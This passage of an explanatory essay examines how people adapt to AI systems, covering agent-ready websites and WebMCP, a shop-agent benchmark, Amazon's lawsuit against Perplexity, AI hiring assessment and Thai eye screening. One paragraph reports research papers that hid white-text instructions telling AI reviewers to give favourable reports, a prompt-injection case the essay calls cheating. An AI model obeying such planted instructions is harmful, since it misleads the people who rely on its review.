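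The Danish principles do exempt cases that need professional judgement from the call for objective criteria, so much depends on who decides which cases those are. A ministry that has to explain why its bill can't run on a computer has a reason to decide that no judgement is needed. Winner's reverse adaptation might enter a statute this way, as officials come to think of a fair rule as one that software can check. It is hard to say whether this has happened in Denmark. The government's own *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) judged the effort "on target, but not there yet", but it was assessing how well ministries were following the principles. Testing Gøtze's worry would require comparing decisions in similar cases before and after a discretionary clause was removed from a law.

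### When software can read a letter

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, weaken one of the arguments for closed rules. A model can pick out the relevant facts from the student's letter about her grandmother, so an authority could keep the phrase "special circumstances" and still automate much of the work. But someone would have to decide whether the model may also rule on the case, and the student would be entitled to ask which circumstances it had treated as special.

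Models can also find the date and total on an invoice wherever the sender has put them. The accounting program still needs them in fixed fields, so developers often make the model return them in a set template, and the customer no longer has to fill in a form.

Governments still require fixed forms. Since January 2026, Belgium has required most businesses to invoice each other with structured data, and a PDF sent by email no longer counts. The European Union will require structured invoices for trade between member states from July 2030. Governments were planning these rules before language models were reliable, so the rules are weak evidence that the models can't read ordinary invoices. But there is a good reason to keep them, which is that software can read a labelled field without having to interpret it. If a model misread one ordinary invoice in a hundred, a company receiving 10,000 a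 year would have 100 wrong entries to find. Some website owners publish structured data for AI agents for the same reason.

Medicine is a better test, because doctors already spend hours putting conversations into forms. An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it, and uses a language model to draft a note under the usual headings of a medical record. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it. The record looks much as it did before, but the doctor types less and can look at the patient.

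UCLA Health tested this in a randomised trial of 238 doctors in 14 specialties, over two months from November 2024. One group received Microsoft's scribe, another received Nabla's, and a third received none. Doctors with Nabla's scribe spent about 10 per cent less time writing notes than the third group, while those with Microsoft's showed no clear change. The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, but the averages cover all visits, so the saving when a scribe was on may well have been larger. Both products may also have improved since then. However, some doctors evidently preferred to work without a scribe, and those who used one found occasional mistakes in the notes, so somebody still has to read them.

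Doctors also have to talk differently when they use AI scribes. A microphone can't pick up that an abdomen is soft or that a rash has faded, so the doctor has to say so aloud during the examination or add it to the note afterwards.

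## Should websites be rebuilt for AI agents?

AI agents can already use ordinary websites, just as the US Postal Service's machines could eventually read ordinary envelopes. An agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, such as finding a pair of shoes online and buying them. But agents are slow and expensive to run on pages designed for people, so several technology companies want website owners to add an interface made for agents.

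An agent can take in an ordinary page as a screenshot, as the code behind the page, or as an accessibility tree. The tree lists the page's headings, links, buttons and fields, and browsers produce it for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. The agent's language model chooses one action, such as clicking a button, and the browser carries it out. The agent then takes in the changed page and the model chooses the next action.

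Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, point out that a screenshot doesn't show the options in a closed menu, while the page's code includes them along with a great deal that the agent doesn't need. The code can run to more than a million tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies charge for. At $2 per million tokens, a 20-step task could cost $40, though that is an extreme case. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, found that agents using the accessibility tree instead cost an average of 52 cents a task.

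### The case for a separate interface

Lù and colleagues think researchers should stop training agents to use websites the way people do, and would rather have website owners build what they call an agentic web interface. If an owner rewrites a site's code, the page may look the same to visitors but completely different to an agent. Each research group then has to find its own way around the problem, and the next redesign may undo that work.

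"Build the Web for Agents, Not Agents for the Web" gives six principles for designing a web interface for AI agents. The interface should be standardised, so that the same action works the same way on every site. It should be human-centric, which includes letting a person pause the agent or change its task. It should be safe, with limits on what an agent can see and do. It should give an optimal representation of the site, containing only what the agent needs for the task. It should be efficient to host, so that agents don't add to the owner's computing costs. And it should be developer-friendly, because the owner's staff will have to build and maintain it.

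They also suggest that a site could make agents wait in a queue when it is busy, or send them small copies of photographs instead of a gallery of more than 100 megabytes. It could also require the user's confirmation before an agent deletes an account.

Lù and colleagues deliberately offer no prototype, so nobody can yet say whether one design could satisfy all six principles. Incentives are also a problem, because website owners would do the work while much of the benefit would go to the agents' makers and users. Lù and colleagues reply that owners would save on servers and could have AI write much of the interface. But an owner saves on servers only if many agents are already visiting the site.

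### Buying shoes by four routes

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy the cheapest white running shoes in size 10 from a particular shop.

On the shop's ordinary pages, the agent finds the search box, types "white running shoes" and presses Enter. It opens the size filter, chooses 10 and sorts the results by price. It opens the first product, adds the shoes to the basket, goes to the checkout, and fills in the name, address and payment details field by field. The model has to process the page again after nearly every action. Steiner and colleagues' agents averaged 23 steps per task this way.

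The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets an agent use a shop without going through its web pages. The shop runs a server that offers the agent a list of functions. The agent calls the search function with the words "white running shoes" and a size, gets back a list of products and prices, and picks the cheapest. It then calls one function to put the shoes in the basket and another to pay. However, each shop can design its own functions, so the agent may have to supply a product's name at one shop and its number at another.

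With NLWeb, the agent sends its request as an ordinary sentence. The shop's own search system interprets it and returns matching products described in schema.org, a shared vocabulary that uses the same label for a price at every shop. To buy the shoes, the agent still calls functions through MCP.

WebMCP puts the functions, called tools, in the web page itself. When the customer opens the shop in a browser, the page registers its tools and the agent gets the list from the browser. The agent calls the search tool, the browser runs the shop's own code, and the customer can watch the results appear. The customer is already signed in, so the agent doesn't need a password. Google Chrome (2026) suggests that sites show a confirmation box before a purchase. If the shop has no tool for a task, such as gift wrapping, the agent can go back to clicking. But it can't find out whether a shop has tools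 until it opens the page.

### An experiment with four shops

Steiner and colleagues, at the University of Mannheim, compared ordinary pages with MCP, NLWeb and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In their version of RAG, a search engine copies the text of all the shops' pages beforehand, and the agent searches the copy instead of visiting the shops. The experiment did not include WebMCP.

The researchers set up four simulated shops with 4,421 product offers taken from real websites, mainly for computer parts and other electronics. In some of the 91 tasks, the agent had to find every offer of a named processor or meet a vaguer request, such as for compact keyboards suited to working away from a desk. In others, it had to find the cheapest suitable product, or fill a basket and check out. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 attempted the tasks by each route.

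The main score was F1, which combines precision, the share of the agent's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that the agent found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose ten offers match a request and the agent returns eight, six of them correct. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6, and its F1 is 0.67. A perfect answer scores 1 on all three.

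| | Ordinary pages | RAG | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **F1, all tasks** | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| **F1, specific products** | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| **F1, vague searches** | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| **F1, cheapest product** | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| **F1, basket and checkout** | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| **Tokens per task** | 241,000 | 47,000 | 140,000 | 71,000 |
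| **Cost per task** | $0.52 | $0.10 | $0.27 | $0.10 |
| **Seconds per task** | 291 | 50 | 62 | 53 |

The agents saved a lot of time because they no longer had to work through one page after another. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret because the routes also used different search engines. On the ordinary pages, agents used each shop's own search box, while the other three routes used a newer kind of search that matches products to a request by meaning. A shop could add that kind of search to its ordinary search box, which would help human customers too.

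Ordinary pages also did slightly better than RAG and MCP on vague searches, although GPT-5 did best with RAG. It scored 0.82 with RAG, 0.78 on the ordinary pages, 0.72 through NLWeb and 0.65 through MCP. Perhaps an agent that has to look around a shop finds products that a single search would miss. But GPT-5 took more than ten minutes per vague search on the ordinary pages, compared with about a minute through NLWeb.

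GPT-4.1 completed every basket and checkout task on the ordinary pages, while the newer GPT-5 completed only two-thirds of them. There were few of these tasks, so a handful of failures changes the score a lot. Still, GPT-4.1's result shows that the tasks could be done on those pages.

RAG had the highest average score, although the shops had built nothing new for its searches. It did have ready-made functions for filling the basket and paying. So an owner who wants agents to find products accurately may only need to let a search engine copy the site, and could build special functions only for purchases.

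Agents using the three alternatives to ordinary pages still made many mistakes. A common one was to accept a product that met most but not all of the requirements, such as a set of memory sticks instead of a single stick with the same capacity. A new interface won't help much if the model has the right information but ignores part of the request.

### Adding tools to an existing page

*Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) tested an idea close to WebMCP. Its system, VOIX, gives developers two new kinds of page element. One describes an action that an agent can take, and the other holds information the agent needs, such as the current list of tasks in a project planner. The agent gets only what the developer puts in these elements. The user's conversation with the agent goes to whichever AI company the user has chosen, and the website doesn't receive it.

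Sixteen developers in six teams spent three days building applications with VOIX, including a drawing program and a fitness planner. They had a workshop, mentors on hand and cash prizes, and all six teams finished. The developers gave VOIX an average of 72 on a standard usability scale of 0 to 100, which Schultze and colleagues compare with an industry average of 68. But with only 16 people and widely varying scores, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 80, so VOIX may be no easier to use than most software.

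In the drawing program, an agent using VOIX rotated a triangle in about one second. Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity, took 89 seconds, and an agent running on a research system called BrowserGym failed. A week's training plan took 14 seconds with VOIX, nearly four minutes with Comet and 21 minutes with BrowserGym.

This comparison favours VOIX because the applications already had tools for such jobs. A user who wanted something the developers hadn't foreseen would get less help. Schultze and colleagues note that a tool that does a whole job at once is fast but may not fit what the user wants, while one that replaces a single click is easy to maintain but saves little time.

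WebMCP has much stronger backing than VOIX but is still experimental. Microsoft and Google helped to develop it, and a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's standards, has issued a draft. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) pointed out in September that the draft was not on track to become a W3C standard. The draft had also kept changing. Some functions were removed in March and another was replaced soon afterwards, so a site that adopted WebMCP early may have had to rewrite its tools.

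Google opened a trial of WebMCP on live websites in June 2026, starting with Chrome 149. Microsoft now has one too, in Edge 159 and later, according to its *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026). Nabors had doubted Microsoft's commitment because Edge then offered WebMCP only as a hidden setting.

Search Engine Journal calls August 2026 the turning point for WebMCP, because until then it had no large group of websites and no agent that ordinary people could use. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, provided the sites, and OpenAI provided the agent by adding WebMCP to the browser in its ChatGPT desktop app. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, showed that it could add tools to a site without changing the owner's code. OpenAI also ran a developer contest, supported by Google Chrome, Shopify and Cloudflare, with $3,000 for each of ten winners.

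A shop owner may get an agent interface without building one. *Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP*, by nekuda, a company that works on shopping by agents, found the same ten tools on every page of the Shopify shops it examined. Some of these tools passed questions to the MCP server that each shop already had. This gives Shopify's shops part of the standardisation that Lù and colleagues wanted, but it also means that Shopify decides much of what an agent can easily do there.

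Most other sites will probably change more slowly. nekuda's *The Agentic Web Summer* argues that most of the web will not be rebuilt for agents any time soon, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic have been putting browsers inside their agents. Agents are also getting better at using ordinary pages, so an owner who waits may never need to rebuild. For a shop that gets many orders through agents, a few search and payment tools are probably worth adding, but there is little reason to rebuild the rest of the site.

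Adding a text file would take less work than rebuilding a site. In 2024, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed that websites publish a file called llms.txt, with a short description of the site and links to its most useful pages. Programmers similarly put instruction files for agents in their code repositories. But llms.txt only helps if AI systems fetch it. In April 2025, John Mueller, who advises website owners at Google, said that as far as he knew no AI company had said it used the file, and that owners could see from their server logs that AI services didn't check for it. That may have changed, and owners can check their own logs, though a request for the file would not show that it had improved any agent's answer.

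### What website owners lose

Agents can cost website owners money even when they work well. An agent that compares prices at four shops adds to the load on all four and buys from at most one or two. Lù and colleagues warn that heavy automated traffic can slow a site down for people.

Sites that depend on advertising have a bigger problem, because a user who gets an agent's summary of an article doesn't see the advertisements. In *Give any website a WebMCP interface*, Cloudflare complains that the crawlers that copy pages for AI systems too often give a site "none of the traffic and little of the credit". It presents WebMCP as better because the agent works on the site itself. That is more useful to a shop, which still makes a sale, than to a newspaper, whose reader may never look at the page.

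Amazon, which sells advertising as well as running a shop and has its own AI shopping products, has tried hard to keep other companies' agents out. The main dispute is over Perplexity's Comet, whose agent takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. According to Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use its shop. Perplexity let the agent use the shop anyway, without the identifying text that would have allowed Amazon to block it.

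Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agent out of Amazon while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, under the court's reasoning, an agent may break the law by entering a customer's account after the website has forbidden it, even with the customer's permission. The order never took full effect because the appeals court put it on hold.

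On 4 August 2026, the appeals court threw the order out. To break the federal law, Perplexity would have had to "access" Amazon's computers, and Smith concluded that it probably hadn't. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, and the agent was a tool, not a person, so the customer was the one gaining access, with the agent's help. The court also thought a ban would "impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reported. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place.

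*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The court was deciding whether to ban the agent temporarily, it considered only two laws, and it relied on how Perplexity's Comet works. A court might rule differently on an agent that visited Amazon directly from its maker's own servers.

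The ruling also didn't require Amazon to let agents in. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse didn't identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details, and bypassed the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it couldn't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

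The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading the appeals court. Constantin notes that Amazon was now relying on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon's conditions of use forbid unauthorised agents, and its customers have agreed to them. If that argument succeeds, website owners could keep agents out by changing their terms, and they would offer agent interfaces only to agents they approve of.

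### Would disabled people benefit?

Some changes made for agents would also help disabled people. If a designer leaves a button unlabeled, it has no name in the accessibility tree and is of little use to either an agent or a blind customer with a screen reader. An owner who adds the label to get more orders from agents also helps that customer. Steiner and colleagues had their agents work from the tree alone because adding screenshots had made the results worse in an earlier test.

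WebMCP weakens this shared interest. An agent can call the shop's payment tool instead of pressing the unlabelled button, so the owner can get the agent's order without fixing the page. Blind customers could use the agent too, and some might prefer it. But they would then depend on an AI company to shop there, and might have trouble checking what the agent had bought.

Schultze and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that a developer may add a feature to the page people see and forget to add the matching tool. Both problems are less likely when people and agents use the same form. WebMCP allows this by letting developers turn an ordinary web form into a tool with a few notes in its code. Microsoft also tells developers to keep a site's normal controls available, so that the site works without an agent. But a site can follow that advice and still have controls that a screen reader can't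 interpret.

Keeping agents out can harm disabled people too. Many sites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software. Lù and colleagues note that these have become harder as agents have improved, which creates barriers for some human visitors. They also point out that a rule against automated visitors would treat a disabled person's assistant the same as a program that copies the whole site. Amazon's block on Muse, for instance, would stop a customer who uses Muse because they can't manage the shop's pages on their own.

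## How do people change what they do for AI systems, and who bears the cost?

A shop owner who rebuilds a website for AI agents chooses to do so and can check whether sales go up. But job applicants, nurses and pedestrians often have to adjust to an AI system that someone else chose, and the deployer seldom counts the time they spend adjusting.

### Job applicants

Job applicants usually don't know how an AI tool will score them, so they have to guess what it favours. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies of these guesses, with 13,342 participants. People who believed an AI would assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor.

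One study also measured how people describe themselves when nobody is assessing them. The 1,138 people who completed it rated how analytically they approach tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human and 5.85 with an AI, so people adjusted their answers for a human too, but less than half as much as for an AI. When they answered again at least four days later, those who had switched from a human assessor to an AI rated themselves as more analytical than before, and those who had switched the other way rated themselves as less analytical.

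In another study, 1,789 online workers ranked four analytical and four intuitive traits by how well each described them. The rankings helped decide who could join a pool of research participants. The ranks of the four analytical traits add up to 10 if they all come first, 26 if they all come last, and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median total was 18 for workers who expected a person to judge them and 16 for those who expected an algorithm, a difference equivalent to moving one analytical trait up two places.

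These shifts are small, but they can matter near a cut-off. Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer who accepts only people scoring above 6 on the seven-point scale, and found that 27 per cent of participants would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some people would cross the line by chance if they answered the same questions twice, so the 27 per cent isn't all due to the AI. A real employer would also look at more than one self-description.

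The evidence from real applicants is weaker. On the freelancing site Upwork, 278 people applied for work as an event planner, and those who expected an AI to assess them rated themselves 0.39 points more analytical on a seven-point scale. But the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment, and the application form told people to "convince" the assessor and asked directly whether they were analytical or intuitive. In a survey of 1,421 applicants who had played a recruitment company's assessment games, those who suspected an algorithm were slightly more likely to say they had adjusted their behaviour (a correlation of 0.12).

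People seem to respond to what they believe about AI, whatever the tool actually rewards. When the researchers asked people to think of reasons why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, the difference between how they presented themselves to AI and to human assessors disappeared. When told that an algorithm might well be able to focus on emotions and intuition, people presented themselves as slightly *less* analytical than they did for a human. Telling applicants that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

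The studies of AI assessment measured how people presented themselves to an assessor and found a shift of a quarter of a point on a questionnaire. They don't show that anyone became a different person. De Bellis went well beyond this evidence in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, saying that "we become what we believe AI wants to see" and that people lose their humanity in the process.

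Unlike writing a ZIP code on an envelope, this adjustment doesn't help the machine do its job. If applicants all move towards the same imagined ideal, the employer learns less about them. Applicants who answer honestly, or who guess wrongly what the tool scores highly, are the most likely to lose out, and they will probably never find out why they were rejected. In a later article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2026) recommend that employers tell candidates what the AI evaluates, check regularly for changes in how candidates behave, and combine AI with human judgement. Telling candidates what the AI evaluates could correct false beliefs, but it would also show them more precisely what to fake.

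Laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City require some employers to disclose that they use AI. Disclosure is fair to applicants, but knowing about the AI also leads them to change their answers, so what else the employer tells them matters.

People may also adjust for the sake of others. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), participants in a bargaining game played more fairly when researchers told them that their choices would train an AI. Lauren Treiman, who led the study, found this encouraging but warned that other people might have different agendas. Whatever the motive, a developer who treats such choices as a record of normal behavior will be mistaken.

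### Nurses and patients in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so Thailand's health ministry wants to screen 60 per cent of people with diabetes each year. Around 2020, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Google developed an AI system that could assess a picture in under ten minutes, and Google researchers studied its use in clinics.

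Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics over eight months. They found that the system required better pictures than busy clinics could reliably produce. Its designers had trained it on high-quality photographs and set it to reject poor ones, because a blur or shadow might hide signs of disease. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

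A retinal camera works best in a dark room, where the pupils widen. In clinics without a dark room, nurses had to manage the lighting as well as the patient. Nurses retook rejected pictures or tried to edit them so that the system would accept them, sometimes without success. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

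Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was a burden for people who had no car or who lost pay by missing work. Nurses found these referrals especially frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected picture. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses, worried about the time, expense and travel, discouraged patients from taking part.

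Google's researchers responded by changing the procedure. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that patients were no longer referred automatically just because their pictures were rejected. Instead, eye specialists began to review those pictures alongside the patients' records. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip, but it put work back on the specialists whose time the system was supposed to save.

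Nurses and patients also benefited when the system worked. Beede and colleagues found that some nurses had been collecting several weeks of normal-looking pictures before sending them off, then typically waiting another week or two for results. With the system, a patient could get an answer before leaving the clinic. Several nurses hoped to use it to improve their own readings, or to prove to doctors who dismissed their opinions that those readings were right. "They don't believe us," one said. Beede told *MIT Technology Review* about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

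The system was also accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system caught 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for the regional specialists who checked the same pictures, and raised false alarms about as often as they did.

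In the same trial, 31.5 per cent of patients got a referral. That figure combines disease, poor eyesight and unusable photographs, so it doesn't show how many people had to travel only because of a bad picture. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of earlier studies, found that patients were more likely to go to a follow-up appointment after AI screening, a considerable benefit. But the studies it covered also lacked data on unusable pictures, and it cites another review in which about 31 studies had excluded such pictures from their results, and with them the patients who bore most of the burden.

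Google has since expanded the programme by licensing the model to other companies. Google says that its partners in India and Thailand aim to provide 6 million screenings over ten years, free to patients. About 1 million of these are to take place in Thailand through the company Perceptra (หวาง, 2025, *Google ร่วมมือ Perceptra ให้บริการตรวจคัดกรองภาวะเบาหวานขึ้นจอประสาทตาด้วย AI แก่ผู้ด้อยโอกาส 1 ล้านคน*). By March 2026, the model had provided more than a million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia, with a diagnosis in as little as two minutes (Hassidim and Chou, 2026, *Google Research at The Check Up*). Outside Google's programme, Thailand's health ministry and the drug company Bayer were promoting AI eye screening in November 2026 with a target of 4 million people, according to the Thai news site Sanook (2026).

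These totals don't include how many photographs the system rejected or how many extra trips patients made. If nurses still had to reject one patient in five, a million attempted screenings would leave 200,000 people without an immediate answer. Better cameras and software have probably reduced that share, which a clinic could easily record.

### Speaking so that a machine understands

When a voice assistant doesn't recognize what someone says, they usually repeat it more slowly. People whose speech the software recognizes poorly have to do this more often.

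In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues ran recorded interviews with Black and white Americans through speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The software made an average of 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Companies have since replaced those versions, so the figures describe the systems people were adapting to in 2020.

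Mengesha and colleagues (2021) asked African American users to keep diaries of their experiences with voice technology. Many changed how they spoke to get better results, and errors made some feel that the technology was not meant for people like them. In an experiment by Cohn and colleagues (2024), African American English speakers spoke more slowly and varied their pitch less when they imagined talking to a voice assistant than when they imagined talking to a friend or a stranger. They did this regardless of how often they said such systems misunderstood them. Because the assistant was imaginary, the experiment doesn't show whether speaking this way would have helped.

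Having to speak slowly to set a kitchen timer is a minor inconvenience. It matters more to someone who has to dictate notes at work or get through an automated telephone line to reach a bank. If two employees must use the same dictation software and one has to correct nearly twice as many words, that employee has less time for the rest of the job, and the employer may see only that this person is slower.

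### Writing for models and detectors

Some writers now tailor their text to language models. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* found that 17 research papers contained instructions telling any AI reviewer to give a favourable report. The instructions were in white text or tiny print that a human reader would miss. This is cheating, but it works only if reviewers have a model read the paper for them, which many conferences forbid.

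Others are trying not to sound like a model. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) reports that words such as "delve" became less common in the abstracts of scientific papers after researchers pointed out in early 2024 that ChatGPT overused them. Other words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant", kept becoming more common. Most likely, scientists kept using the models but removed the words that might give them away. Some who had always written "delve" may have dropped it too, and word counts can't separate the two groups.

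AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text, can lead to false accusations against people who haven't used AI. *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for an English-language test. On average, the detectors classed 61 per cent of these essays as machine-written, but they made almost no such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors relied largely on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's, the error rate fell to about 12 per cent. A student writing in a second language could therefore lower the risk of a false accusation by having ChatGPT revise their essay.

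That study tested detectors from 2023 on a small set of essays, and newer ones may do better. Even so, students can't predict when a detector will be wrong, so they have to protect themselves. In 2025, *The New York Times* reported that some were recording their screens while they wrote, as evidence in case a teacher accused them. Preparing a defence takes up honest students' time, while the university saves time on checking essays.

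### Robots on the pavement

In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy street when she found a Starship Technologies delivery robot blocking the ramp up to the pavement. The traffic lights were about to change, and she had to force her way past the robot to get out of the road. The university suspended its trial of the robots.

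Ackerman needed the ramp, which the city had built for people like her, and the robot used it because it also needed a step-free route. A person who can walk would have stepped over the kerb and perhaps forgotten about it. Smooth, step-free pavement makes a good envelope for a small robot on wheels. The robot's operator pays nothing for it, but the space is narrow, so someone may have to wait or go round.

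Lawmakers have disagreed about who should give way. In 2017, San Francisco issued only a handful of permits for delivery robots, restricted them to areas with few pedestrians, and required a person to stay nearby. Toronto's council banned them from pavements in December 2021, after its accessibility advisers raised concerns. But Pennsylvania, where Ackerman had her encounter, classed them as pedestrians in 2020. Its law allowed them to weigh up to 550 pounds without cargo and travel on pavements at up to 12 miles an hour, several times walking speed.

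A single incident is weak evidence of how often robots block people, and operators can improve their software so that robots keep off ramps while someone is crossing. To find out whether this has worked, a city would have to ask disabled residents, because operators can count collisions but not the people who avoid robots by taking another street or staying at home.

### Who takes the blame

People who work with an automated system may also take the blame when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares them to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation.

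One of her examples is the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel was employed to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Video showed the driver looking down just before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges.

Investigators then found that the car's software had misclassified the woman and that Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the self-driving software was in control. Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in the car, which left one person to watch both the road and the system.

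The driver was partly to blame, since investigators concluded she had been watching her phone. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly. Elish cites decades of research, much of it on pilots, showing that attention drifts when a machine does nearly all the work, and that people respond poorly when they suddenly have to take over. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety management and said the company hadn't dealt with this kind of inattention. Prosecutors nevertheless decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

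Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't see the fault, and that by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already traced it to the manufacturer. She expects operators to be most exposed just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the machine. That is plausible, but she relies on a few famous accidents, far too few to show how often this happens.

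The idea also applies to people who never agreed to operate anything. Google reported that human drivers had caused all but one of the accidents involving its test cars between 2015 and 2017. Many had run into the back of a Google car. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than other drivers expected. The driver behind is usually legally at fault, but if the car's behaviour contributed, a failure to adapt to a new kind of driver is recorded as ordinary human error. Jaywalking rules similarly blamed pedestrians for failing to adapt to cars, and police enforced them unequally.

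Thailand's eye-screening trial handled responsibility better because regional specialists checked every picture, so a nurse was not the only person who could catch the system's mistakes. If clinics drop that check to save money, they will need to decide who is responsible for a missed case, especially if the nurse had edited the photograph so that the system would accept it.

### When is it a fair bargain?

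Many people who adapt to AI systems also gain from them. Learning to use a tool is normal, and people don't usually consider it exploitation to have to learn to type or drive. A nurse who learns to take sharper photographs has a skill that helps human specialists too.

This defence works best when the person who adapts also benefits and could easily have refused. The Newton owners who paid for Palm's Graffiti alphabet could have done without it. A job applicant who dislikes AI assessment can refuse only by giving up the chance of the job. Ackerman could not refuse, and she didn't benefit either, since she hadn't ordered anything.

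A change can benefit people on average and still be unfair to some of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic uses an AI system to screen 100 patients. Eighty get an answer in ten minutes instead of five weeks, and twenty lose a day's pay travelling to another clinic because the system couldn't assess their photographs. The group as a whole is probably better off, but the twenty lose money and don't get the faster service. The clinic could pay their fares or have a specialist look at their photographs the same day, but only if it records who they are.

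To tell a fair bargain from an imposed one, researchers would need to know how much time and money people spend adjusting to AI systems, and whether those same people benefit. They would also need to see what people do when they can easily refuse. If an employer let applicants choose a human assessor without penalty and most still chose the AI, that would be good evidence that they accept the adjustments it requires. Payment also helps make a bargain fair. The delivery workers who closed the doors of Waymo's cars agreed to a price, so Waymo had to treat their time as a cost.

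Surveys can show what people consider fair before a system arrives. Jack Stilgoe and colleagues at University College London surveyed about 4,800 people in Britain on driverless vehicles. Stilgoe reported in 2022 that 87 per cent agreed that it must be clear to other road users when a vehicle is driving itself, and 4 per cent disagreed. In a smaller group of experts, 44 per cent agreed and 28 per cent disagreed.

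People evidently want to know when a car is driverless, but that doesn't mean they are willing to behave differently around it. Someone might support labels so that cyclists can give driverless cars more room, or so that cyclists can complain to the right company if a car comes too close.

A survey about who should adapt would have to specify the change and who would bear the burden. People asked "Should roads be made ready for driverless cars?" might say yes because they imagine smoother roads. They would probably answer differently if asked whether pedestrians should wait longer at crossings so that driverless cars can run on time. The results should also separate people who expect to ride in the cars from people who expect only to walk near them. Otherwise, if most respondents expect to be passengers, their answers could outweigh those of the pedestrians who would have to wait.

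## When does changing the setting beat improving the system?

Changing the setting is sometimes easier for everyone than improving the system. But someone who has to wait longer at a crossing for a driverless car might argue that the company should build a better car instead, and in some cases it should.

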